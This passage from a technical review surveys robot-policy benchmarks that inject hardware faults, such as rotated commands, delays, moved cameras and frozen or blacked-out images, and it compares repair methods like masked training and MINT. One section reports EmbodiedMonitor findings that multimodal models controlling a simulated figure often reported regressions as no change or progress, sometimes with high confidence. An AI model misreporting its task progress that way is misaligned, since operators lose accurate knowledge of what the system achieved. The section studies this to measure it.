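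where $R_\theta$ stands for the rotation. At 25 degrees, the harshest setting, each movement leaves 43 percent of the previous error. A hand that starts 10 cm from its target is 4.3 cm away after one movement, 1.9 cm after two and 0.8 cm after three. The low-level controller makes these corrections from its own joint readings, so they don't depend on the policy noticing anything.

If a policy outputs ten shifts of 1 cm each, the fault rotates every one, and the hand finishes 4.3 cm from where it should be. No later shift in the same action chunk corrects this. The next image may show the error, but the fault will also rotate any correction the policy makes. With rotated commands, the other seven fully tested models averaged between 46.0 and 78.1 percent across the five severities, well below X-VLA's 96.8 percent. Movements of the wrong size harmed X-VLA just as little, as one would expect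 from the same argument.

X-VLA's training data and chunk length differ too, and a more controlled comparison shows that targets are not better in general. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) trained the same kind of model with each type of command and tested it on LIBERO-Plus. The success rate was 85.82 percent with shifts and 61.07 percent with targets, or 71.67 percent with targets that represented rotations differently. Targets did better only when the arm started in an unusual pose. However, LIBERO-Plus does not distort commands, so it does not test the faults that X-VLA resisted.

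For one common calibration fault, shifts have the advantage. If a joint sensor reads too high by a constant amount $b$, then every recorded position contains $b$, but the difference between two recorded positions does not:

$$(q_{t+1} + b) - (q_t + b) = q_{t+1} - q_t.$$

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) argues for shifts when developers combine recordings from several robots, each with its own offset. Shifts help when a fault moves the zero point, although the offset still affects the joint angles that the policy receives as input. Targets help when a fault distorts movements.

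### Commands that arrive late or at the wrong rate

Changing the control rate did considerable harm, although Cui and colleagues had predicted before their tests that it would do little. At the fourth severity level, where the arm takes 5 commands a second instead of 20, pooled success was only 15.3 percent. At the normal rate, the arm has time to cover only about 17 percent of each commanded shift, so the models have learned to command large shifts. At 5 commands a second, the arm covers about 64 percent and overshoots. In one replayed chunk of eight actions, the hand moved 4.8 cm at the normal rate and 17.4 cm at the slow one.

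Overshooting would matter less if the policy received new images sooner. OpenVLA-OFT carries out eight actions between images, which takes 0.4 seconds normally and 1.6 seconds at the slow rate. At the slow rate, it succeeded 9.9 percent as often as with intact hardware. Giving it four times as long to finish raised this to 20.6 percent, but supplying a new image every 0.4 seconds raised it to 80.3 percent. For π0.5, which carries out five actions between images, the same two changes raised the figure from 50.0 percent to 80.4 and 89.0 percent, respectively.

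Delays can be even more damaging. In an early trial, Cui and colleagues delayed each command by 0.4 seconds, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97 percent to 1 percent. They left delays out of the final benchmark because software around the policy can fix the problem by letting the arm settle before requesting a new plan. This works in LIBERO, where objects stay put while the robot waits, but it would not work for an arm taking parts off a moving belt.

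Chen and colleagues kept delays in their benchmark and compared them with dropped commands. With delays of one, three and five control steps, the seven models retained an average of 47.7 percent of their undisturbed success. They retained 70.2 percent when 5, 10 or 20 percent of the commands were replaced with no movement, and every model coped better with dropped commands than with delays. The dropped commands may have done little harm. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 64.0 percent of episodes with a fifth of its commands missing, not far below its 70.0 percent with barely compressed images. This makes sense for a policy that outputs shifts. A missing shift leaves the hand slightly short, which the next image shows, whereas a delay makes every command arrive after the arm has left the position it was meant for.

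### Several changes at once

A real robot may have a bumped camera and a worn motor at the same time. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) asked whether tests of single changes can predict what happens when several occur together. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CTRL, covers six changes: the scene camera, the lighting, the arm's starting pose, image quality, the accuracy of movements, and the wording of the instruction. For each of 400 combinations of task, starting position and settings, they applied each change alone and then all six together with the same settings.

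Overall success rates can be misleading. At the middle severity, OpenVLA-OFT passed all six single tests but failed the combined test in 13.50 percent of cases. In another 13.75 percent, it failed at least one single test but passed the combined one. Because these shares are nearly equal, its success rate in the combined test was only 0.25 percentage points higher than the share of cases in which it passed all six single tests, even though the two results differed in more than a quarter of cases. For another model, VLA-JEPA, three quarters of the failures in the mildest combined test came from cases in which it had passed all six single tests.

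Some of this could be chance, because three of the six policies choose their actions partly at random. When Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for those three, both kinds of reversal occurred at nearly the same rates as before. But random failures also occur at a steady rate, so this does not show that the same cases would reverse again. OpenVLA-OFT is not one of the three, so randomness in its outputs cannot explain its figures. The combined test also cannot show which of the six changes interact, and one of them, the change in wording, does not involve hardware.

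### What a change at reset leaves open

In all of these tests, the fault is present when the policy receives its first image, with the arm in its starting pose and the hand empty. The tests therefore don't cover faults that appear midway, when the arm has already moved and may have actions left to execute from its current chunk. An arm that can pick up a block when its command direction is miscalibrated from the start may still drop the block or hit something if the direction shifts while the arm is holding the block above a bowl.

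The later stages of these episodes do not show how a robot would handle a fault that began at that point. An arm that reaches the bowl with a fault has already coped with it for most of the task, and most runs that could not cope have failed by then. The arm may also have taken an unusual route. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) reports that successful runs on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus can follow substantially different paths under altered inputs, even when the success rate holds up. If the policy has memory, a fault that begins mid-task also makes its record of how the arm responds suddenly out of date, which a fault present from reset does not. The success rates from these benchmarks therefore cannot show whether a robot can carry on when its hardware changes midway through a task.

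## Paired simulation runs that introduce a change during the task

To measure the effect of a mid-task change, researchers need to know how the same attempt would have gone without it. They can run the task twice, once with the change and once without, and compare the results, but the two runs can diverge before the change occurs. Many policies choose their actions partly at random, so the block-lifting arm might approach cleanly in one run and knock the block aside in the other. If the camera then shifts just after the knock and the arm misses the block, either the camera shift or the clumsy approach could be the cause.

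Suppose a policy solves a task in 80 percent of attempts. If it makes two separate attempts with no change in either, the first will succeed and the second will fail 16 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.2). Thousands of separate runs with and without a change would show a fall in the average success rate, but they could not show which failures the change had caused. The same change would also pose different problems in different runs, since the camera might shift when the hand is just above the block in one run and when the hand has drifted off to one side in another.

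### Replaying the same actions up to the onset

In LIBERO-MAX (September 2026), Zhang and colleagues keep the paired runs identical until the change, so any difference between them begins there. They let the policy attempt the task undisturbed and record every action. They then restore the starting state and replay the recorded actions, which brings the simulated arm to the same pose with the objects in the same places. When the hand first comes within 18 cm of the object it is approaching, they introduce the change and the policy resumes control.

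The benchmark has 8,000 pairs, 1,000 for each of eight kinds of change, and every change lasts until the episode ends. Zhang and colleagues ran fourteen policies on all of them: eight VLAs, five world-action models (policies built on models trained to predict how a scene will develop), and one that combines the two approaches. The tasks come from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, a similar collection of altered LIBERO tasks, so many scenes are already unusual when the episode starts. The best policy solved 80.3 percent of cases without the added change.

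All fourteen policies did worse with the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The true harm is slightly greater, because the hand never came close enough to trigger the change in 3.4 to 12.3 percent of cases, depending on the policy. Zhang and colleagues keep those cases in the totals so that a policy cannot look better by failing early.

### Counting gains as well as losses

Each pair of runs has one of four outcomes. For MolmoAct2, the VLA with the highest success rate both with and without the change, the 8,000 pairs divided as follows:

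| | Succeeded with the change | Failed with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded undisturbed | 5,091 | 1,336 |
| Failed undisturbed | 264 | 1,309 |

Without the change, MolmoAct2 solved 5,091 + 1,336 = 6,427 cases, or 80.3 percent. With the change, it solved 5,091 + 264 = 5,355, or 66.9 percent. The 5,091 cases that it solved both times cancel out of the difference, which leaves

$$\frac{264 - 1{,}336}{8{,}000} = -13.4 \text{ percentage points}.$$

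The share of earlier successes that MolmoAct2 lost is a different quantity:

$$\frac{1{,}336}{6{,}427} = 20.8 \text{ percent}.$$

This second figure is larger because it does not count the 264 gains and leaves out the cases that MolmoAct2 could not solve in the first place. The two measures can rank policies differently. SmolVLA had the smallest net fall (11.0 points) but lost the largest share of its successes (56.1 percent).

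A disturbance can turn a failure into a success by chance. Once the camera moves, the policy receives different images and chooses different actions, which can happen to rescue an attempt that was going badly or spoil one that was going well. In a separate experiment on the benchmark's 1,000 camera cases, the world-action model HiMem-WAM lost 66 successes and gained 67 when the camera moved midway, so its success rate hardly changed. Replaying actions removes chance differences between paired runs before the onset but not after it. MolmoAct2's 1,336 losses therefore probably include some attempts that could have succeeded or failed by chance, so the net fall in successes is the safer measure of harm.

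### Moved objects, moved cameras and noisy images

The eight changes differ greatly in how much harm they do. This table shows each one's average effect on success rate across the fourteen policies, in percentage points, and the best and worst results for any single policy.

| Change | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target object moves | −39.9 | −23.9 | −52.5 |
| Noise and blocked patches appear in the images | −29.7 | −17.3 | −67.9 |
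| The destination moves | −27.9 | −13.8 | −52.4 |
| The camera moves | −25.8 | +0.9 | −55.9 |
| Five irrelevant objects appear | −11.8 | −3.5 | −26.3 |
| An obstacle appears near the target | −4.5 | −1.8 | −8.3 |
| The colours change | −4.0 | 0.0 | −24.4 |
| The lighting changes | −1.3 | +0.7 | −7.6 |

Most of the eight changes are to the scene. Only the moved camera and the noisy images resemble hardware faults, and neither cuts off the policy's images as a complete camera failure would. None of the eight alters the arm or gripper, so the benchmark does not test how a policy copes with a joint that locks mid-reach.

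The effect of the two camera changes depends heavily on the policy. X-VLA lost 55.9 points when the camera moved. It also did poorly in LIBERO-RIG when the scene camera was out of place from the start. The world-action model DiT4DiT lost 67.9 points when the images were noisy.

Zhang and colleagues also tried cleaning the noisy images before X-VLA received them, without retraining the policy. Their filter fills in blocked patches and smooths out noise whenever an image looks bad enough, without any signal that a fault has occurred. On 300 cases, it raised X-VLA's success rate with the noise from 40.7 to 47.7 percent, closing about a quarter of the gap to the undisturbed rate. The undisturbed rate itself barely changed, from 66.7 to 67.0 percent.

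The losses from moved objects are harder to interpret because some of the failures may be on tasks that no policy could have solved. Automatic checks confirmed that each object had support, stayed visible and did not collide with anything, but Zhang and colleagues had not finished the human review of whether the altered tasks were still possible.

### Stale actions and more frequent images

If the change happens partway through an action chunk, the remaining actions are stale because the policy chose them using the old view. For six policies with detailed records, the average number of stale actions ranged from 2.0 to 7.5. At LIBERO's normal rate of 20 commands a second, the arm takes about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to carry them out.

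Giving the policy new images more often did not eliminate the gap in success between runs with and without the change. Zhang and colleagues tested four policies on 800 of the pairs, varying the number of actions between images from 2 to 16 (or from 2 to 8 for π0.5). In all 18 combinations of policy and interval, success was between 11.1 and 23.0 points lower with the change than without it. For π0.5, the gap stayed between 12.8 and 13.1 points.

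X-VLA did worse when it received images more often. With a new image every two actions, it succeeded in 21.9 percent of undisturbed runs and 10.8 percent of runs with the change. With a new image every sixteen actions, those rates were 60.4 and 39.2 percent. However, X-VLA also predicted shorter chunks when images were more frequent, and this alone could have lowered its success rates. The results for another VLA, GR00T N1.7, have the same problem, so the other two policies give a better test of the effect of image frequency.

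Fresh images helped far more in the slow-control test by Cui and colleagues, where OpenVLA-OFT acted on each image for 1.6 seconds. The stale actions in LIBERO-MAX usually end much sooner, and a fresh image helps little if the policy cannot interpret the scene.

### A third run to separate timing from the change itself

A policy that fails after the camera moves may be unable to use the new view at all, or it may only have trouble switching to it midway through the task. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues tested three policies on the 1,000 camera cases, moving the camera either before the first image or midway.

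| Policy | Camera never moves | Moved from the start | Moved midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

All three policies did better when the camera moved midway than when it had moved from the start, apparently because the arm had already made progress with the familiar view. In 106 cases, X-VLA succeeded when the camera never moved and when it moved midway, but failed when it had moved from the start. In 74 of those failures, the arm never got within 18 cm of the object. But some failures seem to come from the timing of the move. Across the three policies, 84 cases succeeded when the camera never moved and when it had moved from the start, but failed when it moved midway. In 13 of these, the policy had no stale actions left to execute.

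This comparison has a weakness, though. If the camera is out of place from the first image, the arm takes a different path from its first action, and the runs no longer share a history. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, released in November, gets around this by using CALVIN's chains of five instructions. Suppose a change affects the third instruction. The simulated robot completes the first two instructions with identical actions in three runs, which then continue as follows:

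- In the undisturbed run, nothing changes.
- In the early-change run, the change is in place when the third instruction begins.
- In the mid-motion run, the same change arrives while the robot is carrying out the third instruction, typically when the gripper comes within 6 cm of the object.

If a block jumps 12 cm to the left in the mid-motion run, it is already 12 cm to the left when the third instruction begins in the early-change run. The two runs therefore involve the same change after the same earlier instructions, but at different times.

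Let $Y^B$, $Y^P$ and $Y^M$ stand for the result of the affected instruction in the undisturbed, early-change and mid-motion runs, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The total effect of a mid-motion change is $Y^M - Y^B$. Subtracting $Y^P$ and adding it back changes nothing, but it splits the total in two:

$$Y^M - Y^B = \underbrace{(Y^P - Y^B)}_{\text{cost of the changed world}} + \underbrace{(Y^M - Y^P)}_{\text{effect of timing}}.$$

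Average losses over the same set of cases can be split in the same way. X-VLA, for example, completed 81.8 percent of the affected instructions undisturbed, 69.6 percent with the early change and 73.2 percent with the mid-motion change. The changed world lowered its success rate by 12.2 points, and meeting the change in mid-motion raised it by 3.6, for a total loss of 8.6 points.

The effect of timing combines several factors. When a change comes mid-motion, the robot has already made some progress, which helps, but it also has less time left and may still have to execute actions planned before the change.

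Exact replay was difficult because CALVIN's simulator keeps some information hidden, and restoring a saved state can shift things by up to a centimetre. Pakdamansavoji therefore replays every run from the beginning. As a check, 293 runs went through the whole procedure with no change introduced, and 290 reproduced the original outcome of every instruction.

### When a midway change is easier

Pakdamansavoji formed hypotheses on one set of cases, fixed them, and then tested ten policies on 1,526 other cases each. Across the eight main changes, which closely follow those in LIBERO-MAX, each policy lost between 4.4 and 9.9 points. These losses are smaller than those in LIBERO-MAX, but the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. CALVIN scores each short instruction separately, and the change took effect in only 45 to 81 percent of a policy's cases. In many of the other cases, the policy had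 already failed an earlier instruction. Such cases count as showing no effect.

The table splits the average loss across the ten policies, in percentage points. Perceptual changes affect what the policy sees, and physical changes affect where the arm has to go.

| Change | Kind | Cost of the changed world | Effect of timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and blocked patches in the images | Perceptual | −16.5 | +6.5 |
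| New colours | Perceptual | −10.5 | +2.2 |
| Moved camera | Perceptual | −7.9 | +2.7 |
| New lighting | Perceptual | −7.8 | +2.9 |
| Irrelevant objects | Perceptual | −6.8 | +5.0 |
| Moved target | Physical | −12.1 | +0.1 |
| Obstacle | Physical | −10.1 | +0.1 |
| Moved destination | Physical | −1.4 | −0.9 |

Pakdamansavoji also pooled the cases in which the change took effect to measure the effect of timing. Policies did 5.4 points better when a perceptual change arrived in mid-motion than when it was present from the start of the instruction (95 percent interval 4.3 to 6.4). For physical changes, timing had no detectable effect (−0.6 points, −2.2 to +0.9). The physical group includes two changes to the robot, but leaving them out gives almost the same result (−0.8 points, −2.5 to +0.9). The timing effects for perceptual and physical changes differed by 6.0 points (4.1 to 7.9). This difference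 was positive for all ten policies but statistically significant for only four, so it is better evidence about the policies as a group than about any one of them.

The loss from the changed world differs less between the two kinds, averaging 9.9 points for perceptual changes and 8.3 for physical ones over all cases. Pakdamansavoji does not give intervals for these averages, and the figures for single policies and changes have standard errors of up to about four points. Perceptual changes took effect in 73.6 percent of cases and physical ones in 52.1 percent. Dividing the averages by those shares gives a loss of roughly 13 points for a perceptual change that took effect and 16 for a physical one. So physical changes are not milder than perceptual ones, and they are about as hard to deal with in mid-motion as at the start of an instruction.

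A smaller experiment with three policies suggests that noisy images do the most harm when the noise starts early. The policies lost 6 to 15 points when the noise began with the instruction, 4 to 10 when it began just before the grasp, and at most 3 when it began after contact. The arm may need its cameras mainly until it has hold of the object, but noise that starts later also has less time to do harm, and the mix of tasks differed between the onsets.

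### Rewinding the robot

If policies cope better with a perceptual change in mid-motion because the arm is already partway to its goal, moving the arm back should remove the advantage. Pakdamansavoji tested this by introducing the change in mid-motion, then returning the arm and the policy's memory to their states at the start of the instruction while leaving the change in place. All ten policies did 3.0 to 20.4 points worse after this rewind than when they continued from where they were.

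A stricter test, also fixed in advance, required the success rate of the rewound runs to be within three points of that of the early-change runs. Only three policies, X-VLA, MoDE and Seer-Large, passed. Most of the others probably failed because a rewound robot has to start the instruction again with only the time that was left at the onset. When Pakdamansavoji held the early-change runs to the same time limit, the largest gap, for 3D Diffuser Actor, shrank from 12.4 points to 1.3, and only UniVLA still had a gap of more than two points. This check was made after the results were in, so it is weaker evidence than the planned tests.

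Another variation left the arm where it was but discarded its stale actions. For X-VLA, which carries out 20 actions between images in this benchmark, the stale actions accounted for 4.7 of the 6.2 points by which carrying on beat rewinding. X-VLA had planned them from a clean image, and they still led to the right place because the block had not moved. Discarding them forced it to plan from a corrupted image. Although stale actions are a problem if the block has moved, they can therefore help if only the image has got worse, and a robot that cancels its queue at any sign of trouble would lose that advantage. They don't account for all of the benefit of carrying on, because four policies that replan after every action still did 4.0 to 8.1 points better without the rewind.

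When a target block moved, the hand typically turned towards the block's new position within a few steps, in both failed and successful runs. The hand passed through the old position in only 27 of 150 failures, so policies did not usually fail by reaching for where the block had been.

### The cost to the next instruction

The eight main changes stay in place for the rest of the chain, so a policy that completes the affected instruction has to attempt the next one under the same change. Pakdamansavoji looked at cases in which a policy completed the affected instruction both with and without the change. In these cases, every policy was 5.0 to 16.8 percentage points less likely to complete the next instruction if the change had occurred.

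Comparing the three runs helps to explain why. Among cases in which all three runs completed the affected instruction, success on the next one averaged 85.5 percent in the undisturbed runs, 78.0 percent in the early-change runs and 77.5 percent in the mid-motion runs. Success fell because the change was still in effect, and its timing made almost no difference (−0.5 points, interval −1.6 to +0.5). The continuing change lowered success by 9.7 points when it was perceptual (7.9 to 11.5) and by 3.0 points when it was physical (1.0 to 5.0). Physical changes that arrived in mid-motion lowered success slightly more, by a further 2.2 points (0.3 to 4.0).

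A robot that finishes its current job after its camera slips may therefore not have adapted to the new view. It may have finished because of progress it made before the slip, and it will need the camera again for the next job. These comparisons are limited because they include only cases the policy had already got through, and because the three runs can leave the arm and objects in different positions.

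### A pushed arm and a slipped grasp

Two further changes in CALVIN-MAX act on the robot itself. In one, the simulator pushes the hand 5 or 10 cm sideways, along with any block it is holding. The push lowered success by an average of 5.6 points in cases where it took effect (2.7 to 8.8), and by 4.2 points across all cases assigned to receive it (2.2 to 6.5). The timing of the push made no detectable difference.

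In the other, a block slips out of the gripper while the arm is carrying it. This can happen only if the robot has picked the block up, which it had in 11 to 26 of the 49 cases, depending on the policy. Where the block slipped, success fell by 4.9 points (1.7 to 8.5). The effect of timing means little here, because the gripper is empty at the start of an instruction and nothing can slip from it. In the early-change run, the block instead starts at the spot where it would have landed.

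These losses are modest, but neither change damages the robot. Its motors, gripper and cameras work normally afterwards, so the policy can correct its position or pick the block up again. It would not be able to recover this way if a motor stayed weak or the gripper could no longer close.

The arm push also shows how easily a scoring error can distort a test like this. CALVIN checks whether an instruction has succeeded by comparing the scene with a record of the scene at the start of the instruction. An early version of the benchmark did not update that record properly after a change, so the FLOWER policy appeared to lose 63 points when the simulator pushed its arm while it was carrying a block. After the correction, it lost 1 point.

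### Whether agents notice that a result has been undone

A robot that drops a block needs to realise that an earlier step no longer holds, and success rates alone cannot show whether it does. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in eight general-purpose models that take both images and text, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The models controlled a simulated figure in a home by choosing from 42 ready-made actions, such as picking up an object or opening a door. The simulator handled the detailed movements, so the results apply more to a robot's high-level planner than to the motor policies in the other tests.

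At each step, a model received an image and a text record of its own state, including whatever it was holding. It then had to report how confident it was and whether its last action had brought progress, no change or a regression (the loss of something already achieved). The simulator sometimes interfered in one of 17 ways. Some resembled effector faults, such as a turn that stopped halfway or an object that dropped from the hand. Another turned the lights back on after the model had switched them off. Each model attempted 100 tasks, and about half of the attempts involved no interference.

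Yang and colleagues found that the models recognised real progress fairly well but often reported regressions as no change, or even as progress. In one example, a model was supposed to eat a piece of bread, but the bread fell to the floor. The model inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread and reported progress with 88 percent confidence, although the bread was in plain view and its recorded hunger had not changed. In another, DeepSeek picked up a mop and correctly reported progress. When the mop then dropped, it reported no change with 99 percent confidence. It recognised that the mopping had failed but not that it no longer had the mop.

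The models also tended to report progress when an action had achieved nothing, which is a risk for any robot whose motors can fail without an error message. When a model falsely reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, the share of the task it predicted it would complete rose by an average of 30.6 percentage points, while its forecast accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

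## Experiments that cut or freeze a camera

In the mid-task tests described so far, cameras moved or their images became noisy, but new images kept arriving. Two studies from September 2026 stopped the new images. Jiang and colleagues withheld a camera's images partway through kitchen tasks and counted how often the robot still finished. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaced the images with black ones or repeats of an old one, and also measured what the arm hit, how fast its joints moved and what it dropped.

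### Kitchen tasks with a camera cut partway

Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, MAIL-Bench, uses 18 single-skill tasks from RoboCasa365, such as opening a drawer, turning on a tap and moving an object from a counter to a cabinet. The policies had practised all 18 in training. Each task has 50 fixed scenes, for a total of 900. The robot has a wrist camera and two cameras on its base, which give wider views of the arm and workspace.

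The procedure for each scene is as follows:

1. The policy attempts the task with every camera working. If it fails, the scene plays no further part.
2. If it succeeds, the researchers record how many steps it took.
3. They restart the scene from the same saved state with the same random seed, and cut off some of the cameras after 30, 45 or 60 percent of that number of steps. The images never return.
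4. They do this for the loss of the wrist view, the loss of both outside views, and the loss of all vision, which leaves only proprioception and the instruction.

Each success with intact cameras therefore leads to nine runs with a fault. A policy that opened a drawer in 200 steps, or ten seconds, would lose its camera at step 60, 90 or 120. Timing the fault by the policy's own speed matters because a cut at a fixed step would come late in the task for a fast policy and early for a slow one.

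For task $j$, let $H_j$ be the share of the 50 scenes that the policy solves with intact cameras, and let $M_{c,j}$ be its retained success under fault $c$. The task's score is the average of $H_j$ and the nine values of $M_{c,j}$:

$$S_j = \frac{H_j + M_{1,j} + M_{2,j} + \dots + M_{9,j}}{10}.$$

The overall score is the average of $S_j$ over the 18 tasks.

On the five pick-and-place tasks, the VLA GR00T N1.5 had an intact success rate of 0.732. Its retained success, from the earliest cut to the latest, was 0.163, 0.276 and 0.341 without the wrist view, 0.165, 0.224 and 0.424 without the outside views, and 0.000, 0.000 and 0.010 without any vision. These nine values add up to 1.603, so the score is

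$$\frac{0.732 + 1.603}{10} = 0.234.$$

The nine retained values alone average only 0.178. Intact success makes up a tenth of the score, so a policy that solved 10 percent of the scenes in every task, and still solved those scenes under every fault, would score 0.91. A high score is therefore evidence of robustness but weak evidence of general skill.

The scoring also gives a task zero for every fault if the policy never solves it with intact cameras, even though no fault caused those failures. π0.5 has three such tasks. Its average retained success after the earliest loss of the wrist view is 16.5 percent with those zeros and 19.8 percent without them. Because the faults occur only in scenes that the policy has already solved, the benchmark can record losses but not gains. Some of the losses may be attempts that any small disturbance could have turned into a success or a failure, as in LIBERO-MAX.

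The table gives average retained success over all 18 tasks.

| Views lost | Policy | Cut at 30% | Cut at 45% | Cut at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | π0.5 | 16.5% | 21.9% | 30.7% |
| Wrist | GR00T N1.5 | 16.5% | 26.7% | 37.7% |
| Outside | π0.5 | 34.0% | 36.5% | 47.6% |
| Outside | GR00T N1.5 | 24.7% | 28.5% | 40.7% |
| All | π0.5 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 17.6% |
| All | GR00T N1.5 | 4.8% | 8.9% | 12.4% |

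Cuts made later did less harm in every row, which fits Pakdamansavoji's finding that perceptual changes are less damaging in mid-motion than from the start. Losing the one wrist camera was worse on average than losing both outside cameras, but some tasks showed the opposite pattern. With intact cameras, π0.5 turned on a kitchen tap in 30 scenes. It still succeeded in all 30 when the outside views disappeared at the earliest point, but in none when the wrist view did. Of its 23 successes at closing a fridge door, only 2 survived the loss of the outside views, while 16 survived the loss of the wrist view. Turning a tap handle presumably requires a close view of the fingers, whereas closing a fridge door requires a wide view to locate the door.

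π0.5 could often finish some tasks without vision in the later stages. When it lost every camera at the 60 percent mark, it still closed the fridge in 13 of 23 scenes and slid in the dishwasher rack in 18 of 32. In both tasks, the robot may only have had to continue a push it had already begun.

### Training a policy to do without a sensor

*Sensor Dropout*, a method from *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017), randomly removed whole sensors while a simulated car learned to drive. Policies trained this way did slightly worse than policies trained without the method when every sensor worked, but the latter did poorly once some sensors failed. *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) hid up to 75 percent of the sensor data while training policies for four-legged robots. A policy trained with nothing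 hidden performed very well on complete data but could not infer the robot's state when data were missing.

A policy can be trained to cope with missing sensor readings, or it can be left alone and the missing readings filled in. Peri, Pandit and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure*, using a simulated two-legged walker and the robot Cassie. They trained their own policies with random subsets of sensors switched off and a flag for each joint sensor that showed whether it was working. They gave ordinary policies either a zero or a guess in place of the failed reading. A second network made the guess from the previous ten states.

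On the walker, replacing missing sensor readings with zeros did almost no harm for some sensors but made the score five to twenty times lower for others. Replacing them with guesses narrowed that range but still gave worse results than training with missing sensors, and the gap was large on Cassie. Peri and colleagues suspect that errors compound, because a wrong guess leads the robot into an unfamiliar position, where the next guess is worse. On a real Cassie with a broken shin sensor, their policy kept walking with almost the same gait. Cutting power to the motors, the obvious emergency response, made the robot fall over.

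### Predicted images and when to discard them

MINT, Jiang and colleagues' proposed repair for VLAs, combines both approaches. It begins with 30,000 further training steps in which 40 percent of the recordings have missing views: 17 percent lack the wrist view, 17 percent the outside views and 6 percent both. Most losses start at a random point 30 to 70 percent of the way through the episode and last until the end, and the rest are short gaps. The policy excludes the missing camera from its calculations, so nothing in that camera's image slot can affect the action.

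When a camera fails during a task, MINT also tries to predict what the camera would have shown. If the wrist view or all vision is lost, it measures how each part of the wrist image moved between the last two frames and continues that motion. This suits a wrist camera because most changes in its images come from the camera's own movement.

The outside views need a different method because objects move within them. MINT uses a world model, a network that predicts future images from the robot's actions, to predict both the missing outside views and the wrist view. MINT cannot check the predicted outside views directly, so it continually compares the predicted wrist view with the real image from the wrist camera, which still works. If the two wrist images differ too much, or another check fails, MINT withdraws the predicted views for the rest of the episode and the policy continues without them.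 It also withdraws them after 64 steps, or 3.2 seconds, even if every check passes. Each round of prediction takes about 40 times as much computation as one query to GR00T N1.5.

MINT raised GR00T N1.5's score from 0.246 to 0.462, a gain of 0.216 (95 percent interval 0.190 to 0.240). Further training of any kind might have helped, so Jiang and colleagues trained a control for the same number of steps on the same data, but with no missing views, and gave it the same predicted images. They also tested the MINT policy with prediction switched off.

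| Version of GR00T N1.5 | Success with intact cameras | MAIL-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 0.246 |
| Extra ordinary training, with predicted images | 53.2% | 0.351 |
| Training with missing views, no predicted images | 54.0% | 0.438 |
| Full MINT | 54.4% | 0.462 |

Full MINT scored 0.111 more than the control (0.087 to 0.133), and only training with missing views can explain that difference. Predicted images added 0.024 (0.008 to 0.044), so learning to act without a sensor helped more than predicting its readings, as in the work on Cassie. The predicted images helped most when the outside views disappeared early, raising retained success from 40.5 to 50.4 percent, and did not help when the same views disappeared at the latest point.

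The remaining 0.105 is the difference between the original and the control. It combines the effects of additional ordinary training, predicted images and a change in how often the policy received new images, and these effects can't be separated by comparing the four versions. In the control, ordinary training alone produced nearly all of the improvement in success with intact cameras. This casts doubt on one explanation Jiang and colleagues offer, that training with missing views may produce this improvement by making the policy less dependent on superficial cues in any one view.

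For π0.5, the gain was smaller, at 0.091 (0.063 to 0.129), and there was no matched control. About 0.017 of the gain comes from three tasks that the original π0.5 never solved. The MINT version solved one or two scenes in each, so it no longer received an automatic zero on them. MINT did not help π0.5 when the wrist view was lost at the earliest point tested. Both policies were also trained on the same kind of loss that MAIL-Bench tests, over a similar range of onsets, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of fault.

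### Black images and frozen images

Suh and colleagues studied two of those other forms, using π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on the simulated LIBERO tasks. They altered one camera at a time and left the other working. To find out what proprioception contributes, they trained each model both with and without it. The table gives success rates over 450 episodes per condition with the fault present from the start.

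| Policy | Intact | Scene camera black | Wrist camera black | Scene camera frozen | Wrist camera frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.1% | 28.9% | 13.1% | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| π0.5 without proprioception | 94.4% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GR00T | 98.7% | 51.6% | 12.2% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| GR00T without proprioception | 97.1% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.0% |

A frozen image was worse than a black one for every policy and camera, except for one pair in which both rates were zero. The policy's commands help explain why. During the first 20 steps with a frozen wrist camera, the arm moved in almost exactly the same direction as in an undisturbed run, because the old image was still nearly right. Between steps 50 and 79, the commands bore almost no relation to the undisturbed ones, because the policy was still responding to an image that was now badly out of date. A black image can disturb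 the commands immediately, but it doesn't give the policy false information about where things are.

Suh and colleagues also introduced faults shortly after the gripper had closed, on the set of ten tasks that vary the layout (150 episodes per condition). With proprioception, π0.5 succeeded in 21.3 percent of episodes when the wrist camera went black at the start and 77.3 percent when it went black after closure. When the wrist camera froze instead, the success rates were 0.0 and 69.3 percent. The wrist camera mattered mainly before the gripper closed. Freezing the scene camera kept success low in both cases, at 2.7 percent from the start and 6.7 percent after closure.

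Another experiment by Suh and colleagues suggests why policies fail when the scene camera freezes after the gripper closes. They gave the policies a current image from one camera and a ten-frame-old image from the other, then checked which image the chosen action fitted better. Early in an episode, the action of π0.5 with proprioception matched the wrist image in 77.0 percent of cases. While it was carrying an object, the action matched the scene image in 61.5 percent. An old scene image is therefore especially misleading during carrying, at least for π0.5. GR00T's actions matched the wrist image more often than the scene image at every stage, though only narrowly during carrying. It also failed in over 90 percent of episodes when the scene camera froze after the gripper closed.

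### Equal failure with unequal danger

An arm that stops above the block and an arm that sweeps the dishes off the table both score zero. To tell such failures apart, Suh and colleagues recorded several physical measures, including:

- unwanted contact, the share of steps in which the robot touched anything except the target and the table
- disturbed objects, the share of episodes in which an object other than the target moved more than 2 cm
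- excessive speed, the share of episodes in which any joint exceeded the manufacturer's limit
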